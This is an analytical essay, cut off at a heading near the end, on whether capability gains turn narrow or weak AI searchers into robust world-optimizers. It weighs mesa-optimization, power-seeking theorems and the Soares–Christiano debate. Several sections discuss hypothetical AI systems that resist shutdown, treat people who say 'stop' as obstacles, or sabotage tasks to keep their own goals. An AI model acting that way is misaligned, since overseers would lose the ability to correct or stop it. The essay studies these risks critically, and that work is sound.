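# Whether Capability Gains Turn Bounded or Weak Searchers into Robust World-Optimizers

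## Search inside a machine and control over outcomes in the world

Many AI systems work by search. They generate candidate moves, plans or answers and choose among them using an internal score. A chess program examines possible continuations and plays the move with the highest score; a route planner compares paths and returns the shortest. Such a system can search very well and still have little control over the world, because its domain is narrow or because it looks only a step or two ahead. Other systems have little control because they search badly or search for the wrong thing.

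AI safety researchers disagree about how long that will last. Some think all of these limits reflect a lack of skill, which training will remove as models improve, tasks get longer and developers give models more actions to choose from. Others reply that a narrow domain and a short planning horizon come from how people build and train a system, so it can become extremely skilled and keep both limits. The answer matters because a machine that reliably brings about some outcome despite obstacles is much harder to stop or correct than one that is only skilled at a task.

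The question is difficult partly because people use "optimizer" to mean both a mechanism inside a machine and a pattern in events outside it.

### Definition by mechanism, definition by results

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Identifying an optimizer therefore requires knowing which algorithm the system runs, not just how it behaves. The paper's example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which runs no search but keeps water in a bottle because a human designer optimized it to do so.

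Training is a search over the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Sometimes it may produce a model that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and call its internal objective the mesa-objective. This is whatever objective training, rather than a programmer, happened to find that produced good scores on the training tasks.

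"Search" has no sharp boundary. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* reserves the word for a process that evaluates several candidates before returning the best one. Its central example is the path-finding algorithm A*, and its central counter-example is a thermostat. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, calls such a process selection. He objects that Hubinger and colleagues leave out control processes, which steer something directly without trying alternatives, and he wants "optimization" to cover both selection and control.

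In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system by its outward behavior. It tends to move toward a small set of target states from any state in some larger set, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems for all the starting points that lead to the same final state. *When is a 'basin of attraction' like an octopus?* (2021) gives the example of a swinging pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts. Flint's own example is a sealed building site with workers, materials and a blueprint inside. If some walls are knocked down at night, the workers rebuild them the next day. But if the site is scrambled so badly that no workers are left, it is outside the basin and the house won't be built.

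A system can meet either of these definitions without meeting the other. Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system because it keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch, or even the trunk. Hubinger and colleagues treat plants as carrying out fixed rules that evolution selected, without searching internally.

A model can search internally without controlling outcomes in the world. Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned algorithm that receives a maze and must output a path through it, and they note that a general path-finding search is a compact way to do this. Suppose a model does this flawlessly and a walker follows the printed route with his eyes shut. If someone moves a wall into his path after the route is printed, he stops at the wall, and nothing in the arrangement brings him to the exit. The model still qualifies as a mesa-optimizer, but the model, maze and walker together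 are not an optimizing system whose target is the walker at the exit. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Flint's definition is also too broad to capture what people worry about, because a ball in a valley satisfies it. He responds that systems can satisfy it to different degrees. A ball rolls to the bottom from many positions, but a barrier stops it. If a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom is added, it can lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system withstands more kinds of disturbance. It also becomes fragile in new ways, since a cut wire or a flipped bit can disable the robot. In a review published alongside Flint's essay, the reviewer finds this insufficient, arguing that an agent can steer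 a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which of them it is in, and that this requires learning, which the definition doesn't address.

The reviewer is right, so we need a stricter term. A world-optimizer is a system that reliably brings about a particular outcome in the wider world despite varied and unforeseen obstacles. Neither the ball nor the maze-solver meets this definition.

### The square root of two

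Flint's smallest example is a program of a few lines that computes the square root of two. Working through it with numbers helps distinguish two things that "robust" can mean.

The program looks for the x that minimises (x² − 2)². This expression is zero when x is the square root of two, about 1.41421, and also when x is minus that number. Its slope at any point is 4x(x² − 2). Starting from the guess x = 1, the program repeatedly moves a little way downhill, with a step size of 0.001:

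new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The program stops when the slope's magnitude is smaller than one hundred-millionth, which takes about 1,300 steps. Flint observes that someone can overwrite x with a different number while the program is running and it will still reach the right answer, whereas most software would crash or return nonsense.

Flint says this works from every number the computer can represent, but the code as he prints it works from fewer starting points. The table shows what happens after various interventions (own calculation from Flint's update rule; the figures are not in his essay).

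| Number written into x | Next value | Where the program ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original guess) | 1.004 | 1.41421 |
| 3 | 2.916 | 1.41421 |
| 17 | −2.516 | −1.41421 |
| 40 | −215.68 | nowhere: the values grow without limit |
| 0 | 0 | stops at once, with the wrong answer 0 |

Each update multiplies x by (1.008 − 0.004x²), which explains the pattern. For x between 0 and about 15.9, that factor is positive and the program recovers. Somewhat above 15.9, the factor is negative, so the guess jumps across zero and the program mostly settles on the negative root. Beyond about 22.4, the factor is below −1, so each guess is farther from zero than the last. Starting from 40, the guesses go to −216, then about 39,900, then about −250 billion. After five steps the number has about 93 digits, and the computer can no longer evaluate the expression.

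A better step-size rule fixes this. Replacing the fixed 0.001 with 1/(8x²) makes the update the average of x and 2/x, which is Newton's method for square roots. Starting from 40, the guesses are now 20.025, 10.06, 5.13 and so on, and after eight steps they match the true value to seven decimal places. The program is now much more skilled and has a much wider basin of attraction, since it recovers from any positive number within the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

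If someone cuts the power, the program stops. No step-size rule can prevent this, because such a rule only determines the next value of x. Surviving the cut would take a battery, a saved copy on another machine, or a person who restarts the job. The program has no action that would secure any of these, and nothing in it represents the electricity supply. Flint measures robustness by both the number of dimensions along which one can disturb a system and the size of the disturbance it absorbs along each. Newton's rule increased the disturbance the program can absorb along its one dimension but did not add any dimensions.

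This proves only that skill and breadth don't have to go together. Nobody trained this program, and it has room for only one number, whereas a large language model has learned from a lot of text about power supplies. Whether skill and breadth can also be separate in trained systems is an empirical question.

### Objections to defining optimization by results

The result of Flint's test depends on how one describes the states. If one adds to any system's description a thousand imaginary switches that reset to zero at every moment, the set of possible starting states becomes enormous while the set of end states grows no larger. The system then looks like a powerful optimizer, although nothing about it has changed. The result also depends on the choice of target. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, since a nudge leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return. But if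 the satellite is low enough to experience air drag, one could choose "wreckage on the ground" as the target, and drag will bring it there from a wide range of orbits.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a general version of this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that any measurement of agency presupposes choices about where the agent's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, what counts as a meaningful goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Without such choices, one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and so no longer an objective feature of a system.

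A comparison between a weaker and a stronger version of the same system needs to use the same states, target and disturbances for both, chosen before looking at the results. The choice can change the conclusion. For example, Flint responds to a worry about systems that eventually run down by saying that one could simply assume an external power source. Anyone who assumes this for the square-root program removes the power cut from the test, and will conclude that Newton's rule made the program robust without qualification.

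One-shot optimizers are also a problem for the definition. A program can minimise some functions in a single pass by working out the formula for the slope and solving for the point where it is zero. This looks like optimization, but the program has no running guess to disturb and does not approach a target gradually. The definition can still cover this case if the whole state of the computer is treated as the thing that moves, but it is then hard to exclude ordinary programs that simply finish with the right answer. I think the objection succeeds as a point about the meaning of the word "optimizer".

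 It has little bearing on world-optimizers, which by definition meet obstacles along the way.

### Three ways to fall short, and three kinds of gain

A system that searches can fail to control outcomes for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

A weak searcher searches too shallowly or inaccurately to find good options even in its own domain. Flint's original program is weak when x is 40. Weakness can also hide what a searcher is optimising for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and whose model of the world wrongly implies that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. The robot cleans well because of this error and would stop cleaning if the error were corrected.

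A misdirected searcher searches well for something other than what its designers intended. In another example from the same paper, designers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects. Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, separates the robustness of a system's capabilities from the robustness of its alignment. The red-door agent shows why this distinction is useful, since it can still navigate well in the new maze while failing to pursue the intended goal.

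A bounded searcher searches well and for the right thing, but only over a restricted domain or a short period. The square-root program with Newton's rule is an example. It has no obvious place in Mikulik's distinction, because it is competent at its task and has the right aim, yet does nothing to prevent itself from being unplugged.

The gains that might repair these failures are also of several kinds:

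- **More skill** means finding better options with the same domain and the same actions. Newton's rule is a gain of this kind.
- **Longer horizons** mean that the system works on tasks that take more steps or more time, so that success depends on events further off. A calculation that runs for a month will probably meet a power cut; one that runs for a millisecond will not.
- **Wider action spaces** mean that more actions are open to the system. Someone might give the square-root program a command that starts a copy of itself on another machine.

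Developers can widen a system's action space without improving its search, and the system may have a new command for years without using it to achieve anything. But new AI agents often have gains of all three kinds at once, so if an agent copes with more obstacles than its predecessor, that alone does not show that greater skill was the cause.

### The claim, taken apart

The claim that capability gains turn weak or bounded searchers into world-optimizers rests on three premises:

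1. **Missing skill.** The failures are shortages of skill, so that a system which became skilled enough would no longer have them.
2. **Reward.** Training rewards the removal of these failures.
3. **Carry-over.** Once training has removed them on its own tasks, the improvement extends to situations outside the training domain.

The missing-skill premise is most plausible for weak searchers, where it is close to true by definition. It does not hold in the same way for misdirected searchers, because a red-door agent that gets better at mazes reaches red objects sooner. A defender of the claim should say that more skill may make such an agent a world-optimizer for the wrong outcome, which is still a concern. For bounded searchers, the premise is an empirical claim that could prove false. It would gain support if researchers raised a system's skill while holding its training domain, horizon and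 actions fixed, and the system then began to handle obstacles from outside that domain. Large gains in skill with no change in the range of things the system acts on would count against it, and game engines that grow stronger are the obvious place to look for such cases.

For the reward premise there is a simple mathematical argument. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies under consideration. It costs f(x) bits of that budget to produce a model that can do x bits of searching for itself when it meets a situation. Training spreads what is left of the budget across all N situations, while the model can apply its full x bits to whichever one it faces. The optimization reaching each situation is therefore

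(P − f(x))/N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N: it pays to build in more search until the cost of one further bit equals the number of situations. Take P = 1,000 and f(x) = x² as an illustration (own figures). With 2 situations the best x is 1, and nearly all of the 500.5 bits that reach each situation come from prior tuning. With 60 situations the best x is 30, and tuning adds fewer than 2 bits.

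Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. Even taken at face value, it supports only part of the claim. It gives a reason why varied training should reward stronger search, so it bears on weak searchers. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest avoiding stronger search by keeping each system's training tasks highly restricted and combining many narrow services. But nothing in the formula makes the search reach beyond the situations in the training set, or look further ahead than the training reward does. The AI researcher Nate Soares's argument that long tasks reward persistence is meant to fill part of this gap.

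Comparing training runs would directly test the premise that training rewards removing the limitation. Suppose two agents are identical except that only one has a reward that depends on events far in the future, or on recovery from interruptions. If that agent learns to plan ahead or to recover, as its reward requires, and the other does not, then training does reward removing the limitation under those conditions. It would count against the premise if agents reached top scores on long and varied tasks with the limitation intact, or if developers could penalise far-sighted behaviour with little loss of performance.

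The carry-over premise is the hardest to test, because a good test needs obstacles that training did not contain. It would be supported if an agent that had learned to work around broken software also worked around a withdrawn permission or an imminent shutdown to reach the same outcome, or if an agent pursued one outcome across many unfamiliar settings. Competence that collapsed on tasks slightly different from those in training would count against it. So would an agent that stayed competent in new settings but pursued a different result on each attempt, since a world-optimizer has to bring about a particular outcome reliably.

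## The argument that long tasks demand persistent pursuit of outcomes

The best-known argument that greater skill will lead AI systems to control outcomes comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. By 2023, large language models could write essays and code but did not seem to want anything, and critics asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-driven machines would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or writing a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He regards their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks as more or less the same fact. If he is right, AI systems that get better at long tasks will also act more as though they want things.

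Soares uses "want" to describe a pattern of behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever goes on inside it. In an example he borrows from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This meaning of "want" is close to the definition of a world-optimizer, and Soares adds that a system can want an outcome to a greater or lesser degree.

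### From surprises to persistence

A long task in the real world runs into things that nobody foresaw, and Soares argues that a plan listing a response to every possible surprise would be far too large. His example is a biologist whose every experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose there are 20 experiments and each can come out in ten ways (own figures). A complete plan needs a branch for each of the 10²⁰ sequences of results, while a biologist who waits for the results has to deal with only 20 of them. Some results also force the biologist to rethink the subject, and a complete plan would have to include that rethinking even for results that never occur. So in practice the plan has to include someone or something that reasons as the results come in.

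If a system makes a new plan after every surprise but aims each plan at something different, it would rarely reach its original target. Soares concludes that to succeed at long tasks, a system must understand obstacles, get around them and return to the same target, which is what he means by "wanting".

Soares also claims, though he says he has even less argument for this, that the system's target need not be the one developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admired them, and then invented birth control. Soares says that a system that is good at removing obstacles and has the wrong target would treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

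One commenter on his essay questioned its history, noting that an Egyptian papyrus from about 1850 BCE contains contraceptive recipes. Long before the modern pill, then, an attentive observer would have noticed that what people want differs from what spreads their genes. If AI systems are similar, their developers may notice such a mismatch while the systems are still weak.

Soares calls his argument vague and almost tautological. If wanting means succeeding despite obstacles, and long tasks contain obstacles, then succeeding at long tasks involves some wanting by definition. The claim becomes substantial only when one asks which obstacles the system can overcome and whether it keeps the same target from one task to the next.

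### How much recovery a long task rewards

A little arithmetic shows why length matters. Suppose that every step of a task has a 2% chance of producing an obstacle, and that an obstacle ruins the task unless the system recovers from it. If the system recovers from a share r of obstacles, its chance of finishing a task of n steps is

(1 − 0.02 × (1 − r))ⁿ

The table gives the results for a short task and a long one (own figures).

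| Share of obstacles overcome | Success on 10 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 98% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 90% |

A system that never recovers still does fairly well on the short task but almost always fails on the long one, so training that rewards the final result on the long task will strongly favour recovery. This supports the premise that training rewards removing the limitation.

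The same arithmetic also limits the argument. As another commenter pointed out, a system that succeeds with probability p only has to overcome obstacles common enough to push its failure rate above 1 − p. Suppose people try to stop the system in one training run out of 10,000. A system that gives way every time loses at most 0.01 percentage points of its success rate, so training would hardly favor resistance. If developers reward the system for stopping when told to, training would favor compliance instead. Resistance to shutdown would have to generalize from persistence learned on ordinary obstacles, such as missing files and failed tests.

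Long tasks also need not be unpredictable. A novel takes a long time to write, but no one interferes with the draft along the way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who became Soares's main critic in this debate, noted that a writer can foreshadow an event by first deciding what will happen and then planting hints. Chess also complicates the argument. Soares allows that a chess program has a little of the wanting he describes, since it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent moves. A commenter replied that the program does nothing if someone overturns the board, swaps the pieces or declines to carry out its moves. Either the program wants to win, in which case wanting in this sense tells us little about behaviour away from the board, or it plans many moves ahead without wanting anything.

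Soares can accept the first option and answer that an engineering project, unlike a board game, has no fixed limits on where obstacles can arise. That is a fair answer for open-ended work, but it means the argument depends on how open-ended the task is, and a long task isn't enough by itself.

Some measurements support the link between adaptability and harder tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable performance on long tasks, and tests this with small artificial exercises. Scores on a simple adaptability exercise, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems. Three other exercises correlated at above 0.8. The results are preliminary, and a model that is better in general will tend to score higher on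 both kinds of test. The correlations fit Soares's view that flexible problem-solving and long tasks go together, but they can't show whether a model will keep pursuing a target when its users want it to stop.

### Why varied tasks favour learned search

Soares argues about behaviour and leaves open what kind of algorithm would produce it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider the algorithm in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of their 2019 work on learned search. They ask when training will produce a model that searches for good actions and when it will produce one that applies stored rules.

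Whether training produces a searcher depends partly on the task. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so no searcher is needed. Chess, Go and shogi have too many positions for simple rules to give perfect play, and at the time of writing the best programs for those games relied on hand-coded tree search.

The first advantage of search is that it generalises. A stored rule has to work in every situation where the model might apply it, while a search only has to find the best action for the current one. A searcher can therefore respond to a new situation at once, whereas rules that fail there stay wrong until further training corrects them. Hubinger and colleagues' formula for splitting a training budget expresses the same idea. Their argument closely resembles Soares's argument about the biologist, since in both there are too many cases to prepare for and some of the thinking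 has to happen on the spot.

The second advantage is brevity. Training tends to produce simple solutions, and general path-finding is a compact one, so Hubinger and colleagues think training might produce a general maze-solver even if the training set contained only a single long maze. If so, training on a narrow set of tasks does not guarantee narrow competence.

Hubinger and colleagues also list considerations against models learning to search. Search takes time when the model runs, so a penalty on running time favours stored rules. Training usually improves a model in small steps, so it might never reach a complete search procedure if a partial one is useless. If programmers build in a search procedure by hand, the model may not need to learn its own. Memory, however, favours search, because a model that can save intermediate results has more time for it. The researchers leave open how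 strongly all these considerations favour search under realistic training methods.

Their formula has a weakness, which they acknowledge in a footnote. It depends on the number of distinct situations in an environment, which can be counted in several ways. An office agent that files invoices for a thousand companies faces a thousand situations or one, depending on how different the invoices look to whoever is counting. This doesn't change the direction of the argument, since more variety still favours search under any fixed way of counting.

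A system can learn to search without being the kind Soares describes. His argument requires a system that searches again when the world departs from its plan, and whose target is an event in the world, unlike the maze-solver that prints a route. Varied tasks will favour such a system only if those events affect the reward.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner and four co-authors, proves a result that seems to supply the missing connection between pursuing goals and resisting interference. The paper studies an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, and each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and adds up the results.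 When γ is 0, only the reward from the next state counts, and as γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total from any state.

Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best total an agent could earn from there:

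POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the optimal total reward starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent receives regardless of what it does next. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. A state has high power if an agent there could do well under many different goals.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to choose actions that keep more options open. "Most" means that if you reassign any reward function's values to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the action with more options as favour the other. One part of the result holds for every discount factor, but it requires that the larger set of options contain a copy of the smaller one. Another part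 applies when the discount factor is close to 1, and it counts only the situations in which an agent can remain forever. Being switched off is usually one such situation, while staying on leads to many.

A small example makes the role of the discount factor visible. A machine has two buttons. The first switches it off for good. The second takes it into a corridor, from which it must enter one of n rooms and stay there. The off state, the corridor and each room have rewards drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. Comparing the totals, the optimal machine avoids the off button when

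(1 − γ) × corridor + γ × best room > off

where each word represents the reward for that state. The best of n rooms has an average reward of n/(n + 1), so the chance that the machine avoids switching off is (1 − γ)/2 + γn/(n + 1). The table gives some values (own calculation).

| Discount factor γ | 3 rooms | 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
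| 0.99 | 74.8% | 98.5% |

Extra rooms make a large difference for a far-sighted machine but none for a machine whose objective depends only on its next state. This suggests that two of the gains that might turn a bounded searcher into a world-optimizer, a wider choice of actions and a longer horizon, reinforce each other.

However, the theorem concerns optimal policies, and people don't build AI systems by drawing a reward function at random and computing its optimal policy. Developers choose the reward, and they can give the off state a high value whenever someone asks the machine to stop. It then doesn't matter that most other reward functions would favour staying on. Training also finds policies that scored well in the training situations, and these may be far from optimal elsewhere. A trained model also need not pursue its reward at all, as in the case of the red-door agent. To apply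 the theorem to a trained system, one would have to show that the system behaves at least roughly as an optimal agent would for some far-sighted goal, which is most of what Soares set out to establish.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano agrees that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things in Soares's sense, but he objects that the meaning of "want" changes partway through the argument.

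In one sense, a model wants X if, when prompted, it proposes good ways to get X and adapts them when obstacles appear. Language models could already do this to some extent in 2023. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its records to a new database, and the next morning asks it to move them back. An agent that wants things only in this sense works just as hard on the second job as on the first. In the other sense, an agent keeps the same target when the prompt changes and will undermine tests and safety measures that threaten that target, so it might sabotage the move back.

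Christiano argues that warnings about AI risk rely on the second meaning, because they require that people be unable to choose or test what the system wants. Success at long tasks demonstrates only the first. A system can be very good at finding the action that would lead to the most X without being attached to X. The test is to ask it for Y and see whether it still pursues X.

He also has a different theory of where lasting wants would come from. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different settings is likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanied reward in training, and that this tendency grows with general competence and has little to do with task length. Each new model therefore provides some evidence, and he thought Soares should already have changed his mind a little as models got better at longer tasks without acquiring goals of their own. He asked which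 task an AI system would be unable to do until it wanted things. Another participant offered a test that Soares had proposed in a different discussion, which was to train a model on nothing written after 1990 and see whether it comes up with certain later ideas about what a superintelligent machine should aim for. This would test originality well, but a model could pass it without facing any practical obstacles.

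Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, disputed the inference from replanning to persistence. He argued that even if nobody can write the whole plan in advance, one can still ask a model at every stage which action looks best now. In his example, a person reviews the model's work one hour at a time and rates how well it seems to serve an objective six months away. The model learns to produce an hour of work that the reviewer will rate highly, while the reviewer keeps track of the six-month objective. Greenblatt compared this to an employee who thinks only about today and whose manager plans for the year.

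This seems to me the most damaging objection to the argument as Soares wrote it, because it undercuts his conclusion even if he is right about the size of plans. Greenblatt acknowledges that a model trained on hourly ratings may do worse than one trained on results. But feedback on results that take months to arrive is very expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to rate shorter pieces of work anyway.

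Soares had anticipated something like it. He wrote that if a machine takes in observations as they arrive and returns one action at a time, people will by default be unable to interpret its actions, and calling it an oracle only makes people feel safer. The disagreement is then about whether a reviewer can tell a good hour of work from a bad one. A competent reviewer often can for ordinary office work. But if the work is research that the reviewer doesn't understand, the ratings might reward work that only looks promising.

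### Wanting and controllability

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose view is close to Soares's, answered that Christiano had included too much in the meaning of "want", which should not require that people be unable to control what an agent wants. He argued that an agent that pursues whatever its prompt specifies, and reasons in text that people can read, would be safe and would still want things. He preferred to first agree that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and then ask whether people will be able to see and choose what future systems want.

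On the second question, he and Greenblatt held similar views. Human engineers wrote the prompts for the agents of 2023, as well as the scaffold, the software that calls the model repeatedly and feeds results back to it. Anyone could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. Both men thought that heavy use of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its actions earn, could reduce this transparency. The model's persistence would then come from training that nobody fully understands, and its written reasoning might stop reflecting what drives its actions. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a large part of agent training, so this worry applies far more to current systems than to those of 2023.

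Christiano replied that if Soares meant only this, he could have made the point by giving examples of language-model agents achieving goals and warning that more competent agents would be more dangerous if their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly the short version of the argument he already gave people.

This compromise resolves much of the dispute, but it leaves one claim in Soares's essay unsupported. He wrote that a capable system would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. An agent that takes its goals from its latest instructions would instead treat "stop" as a new goal. Soares's conclusion about shutdown requires Christiano's second meaning, but his argument from long tasks supports only the first.

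Being controllable doesn't make an agent harmless. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the power-seeking result to decision procedures that are not optimal. They showed that the result holds if a procedure is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its objective changes its choices to match. An agent that will take on any goal in a prompt has something like this property. If users gave it long-term goals at random, many of those goals would be easier to achieve with more resources and no interruptions. Users don't choose goals at random, and they can include an instruction to stop when asked, but someone who leaves that out may get more persistence than they intended.

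### The forecast about novels

Turner, whose theorem people often cite in support of arguments like Soares's, was unconvinced by this one and asked for predictions that could prove it wrong. In the comments, he predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without becoming goal-directed in general. He also expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that explicitly prompt for it by making the model plan, criticise, act and review in a loop.

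Turner gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems would be able to write novels that win at least half of their comparisons with a randomly selected novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be either human raters who did not know which book was which, or language models that agreed with human raters at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If that happened, he was 85% confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 60% that tool-like systems would be able to write such novels by that date (own calculation).

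The date has passed, apparently without a public resolution of either forecast. Resolving the first requires a large blind comparison of whole novels, but researchers have mostly tested shorter writing. *AutoFiction*, a 2026 project for generating and evaluating long fiction, criticizes existing tests for providing little evidence about book-length work. It hosts 41 AI-generated books and collects reviews, comments on chapters and paragraphs, and data such as reading time. This feedback is useful, but it does not come from a blind comparison with novels from a bookstore.

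The second forecast has a worse problem, because Turner did not define "tool-like" and said he knew of no definition that Soares's side would accept. Other commenters objected that this was exactly what was in dispute, and one thought science was several insights away from being able to define it. Turner answered that a bet needs only judges, and suggested asking a group of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. Such a poll would at least have been possible, and it would have recorded what each side expected to see.

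Even a clear win for the AI novelists would have been weak evidence for or against Soares's main claim, because writing a novel is a long task that outside events rarely disrupt. Software projects are a better test, and agents now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. But that success doesn't show whether an agent would keep pursuing an outcome after its user had changed plans.

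### Where this leaves the three premises

The premise about reward is the strongest of the argument's three. If developers reward the final result of long, unpredictable tasks, training will favour systems that recover from obstacles, and Hubinger and colleagues give good reasons why those systems would search for solutions rather than rely on stored rules. But the conclusion depends on how developers give feedback, and Greenblatt's hourly ratings would reward something other than the final result.

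The premise about missing skill was never much in doubt for weak searchers, but Soares mostly assumes it for bounded ones. His examples are tasks that already involve the wider world, so a system must deal with it to succeed. He gives no reason to think that a system that gets better at a closed task will develop goals about events outside that task.

Soares also assumes the carry-over premise. Working around a broken tool is similar to working around a person who says stop only if the system treats them as similar, and training can teach it to tell them apart. Persistence within a task also differs from persistence across tasks. An agent might pursue a thousand different goals for a thousand users, each with great determination, and drop each goal when the job ends. It would pass Soares's test every time without steering the world towards any single outcome.

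## The argument that a system's domain is set by design, not by skill

People who expect narrow systems to stay narrow argue that a system's domain depends on what its designers put into the search, and that searching harder doesn't change it. They begin with closed tasks such as chess, where programs have improved for decades without reacting to anything off the board, whereas Soares begins with open-ended tasks.

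### What extra search can't add

A searching program needs a set A of actions to choose from, a model M that predicts what each action will lead to, and a score U for the predicted results. It then picks

the action in A for which M predicts the highest average U

In a chess program, A contains the legal moves, M contains the rules of the game, and U is an estimate of the chance of winning.

With more computation, the program can compare more actions and follow their consequences further, so its choice comes closer to the best action in A according to M. It still can't pick an action outside A, or prefer an action because of an effect that M leaves out. A sacrifice in chess might anger an opponent, for example, but a program whose model contains only board positions can't choose the move for that reason, however many positions it examines.

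Suppose the opponent overturns the board in 5% of games. If the program wins 60% of the other games, its overall success rate is 57%. Winning 90% of them raises the rate to 85.5%, and perfect play raises it to 95%. To exceed 95%, the program would need an action such as calling the referee, or a model that includes the opponent's temper.

Extra training, unlike extra search, can change M. A neural network learns to represent whatever helps it score well, so it gains nothing from representing an overturned board if nobody overturns one in the training games. But if insulting moves provoked opponents into abandoning games during training, and the developers counted those games as losses, the network could learn to avoid such moves. The argument therefore holds without qualification for extra search, but holds for extra training only while the training games and the reward exclude the outside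 world.

The essay *Chess bots do not have goals* makes the argument about training most fully. It notes that a chess program doesn't seek out more games to win or try to frustrate human opponents, and that deeper networks and longer training would not change this because training never rewarded such behaviour. Many different goals would produce the same choices among legal moves, and only a few of them would look like "trying to win" in the real world. Training on legal moves mildly disfavours those few, since any part of the network that represents the room where the game is played is not helping to evaluate the position.

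### What decades of chess engines show

Computers had been better than humans at chess for at least 25 years when the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote *Playing chess with large language models* (2023). In that time, engines also began winning from a wider range of positions. The *'AI chess' directory* lists a 2025 account of playing LeelaQueenOdds, an engine built to play people while starting without its queen. In Flint's terms, chess engines' basin of attraction has grown, at least against human opponents.

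Chess engines still misjudge some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a locked position in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, rates White as clearly winning until the draw under the fifty-move rule is close enough for its search to reach. A deeper search or a better evaluation would fix this lack of skill, but neither would make Stockfish respond to someone overturning the board.

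A chess computer could threaten humans in order to win only if its model included them and its actions could reach them, and neither is true of an existing engine. Some warnings about AI seem to conflict with this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post, paraphrases the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro as claiming that if a computer's goal is to win at chess, anything in its way is under threat, including humans.

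The people most worried about AI do not necessarily dispute this. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replying to *Chess bots do not have goals*, had never heard anyone say that enough optimization would make a chess engine dangerous. The employee thinks engines do pursue goals but are safe because they have so few possible outputs. A move is a pair of squares, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 moves, plus a choice of piece when a pawn reaches the last rank (own calculation). Someone could check the whole list in advance, which is impossible for a system that writes text.

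The essay's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs, and narrowness is the better test. A system that advises a general to "attack" or "wait" has only two outputs, but a lot depends on which one it gives and why. The 4,032 chess moves are harmless because nothing outside the game depends on them.

Chess engines therefore show that a system can stay limited to its domain even as its skill increases enormously. But they are the easiest case, because their actions, model and score all leave out the wider world. Two proposals are meant to keep limits in place for systems that do much more useful work.

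### Drexler's bounded services

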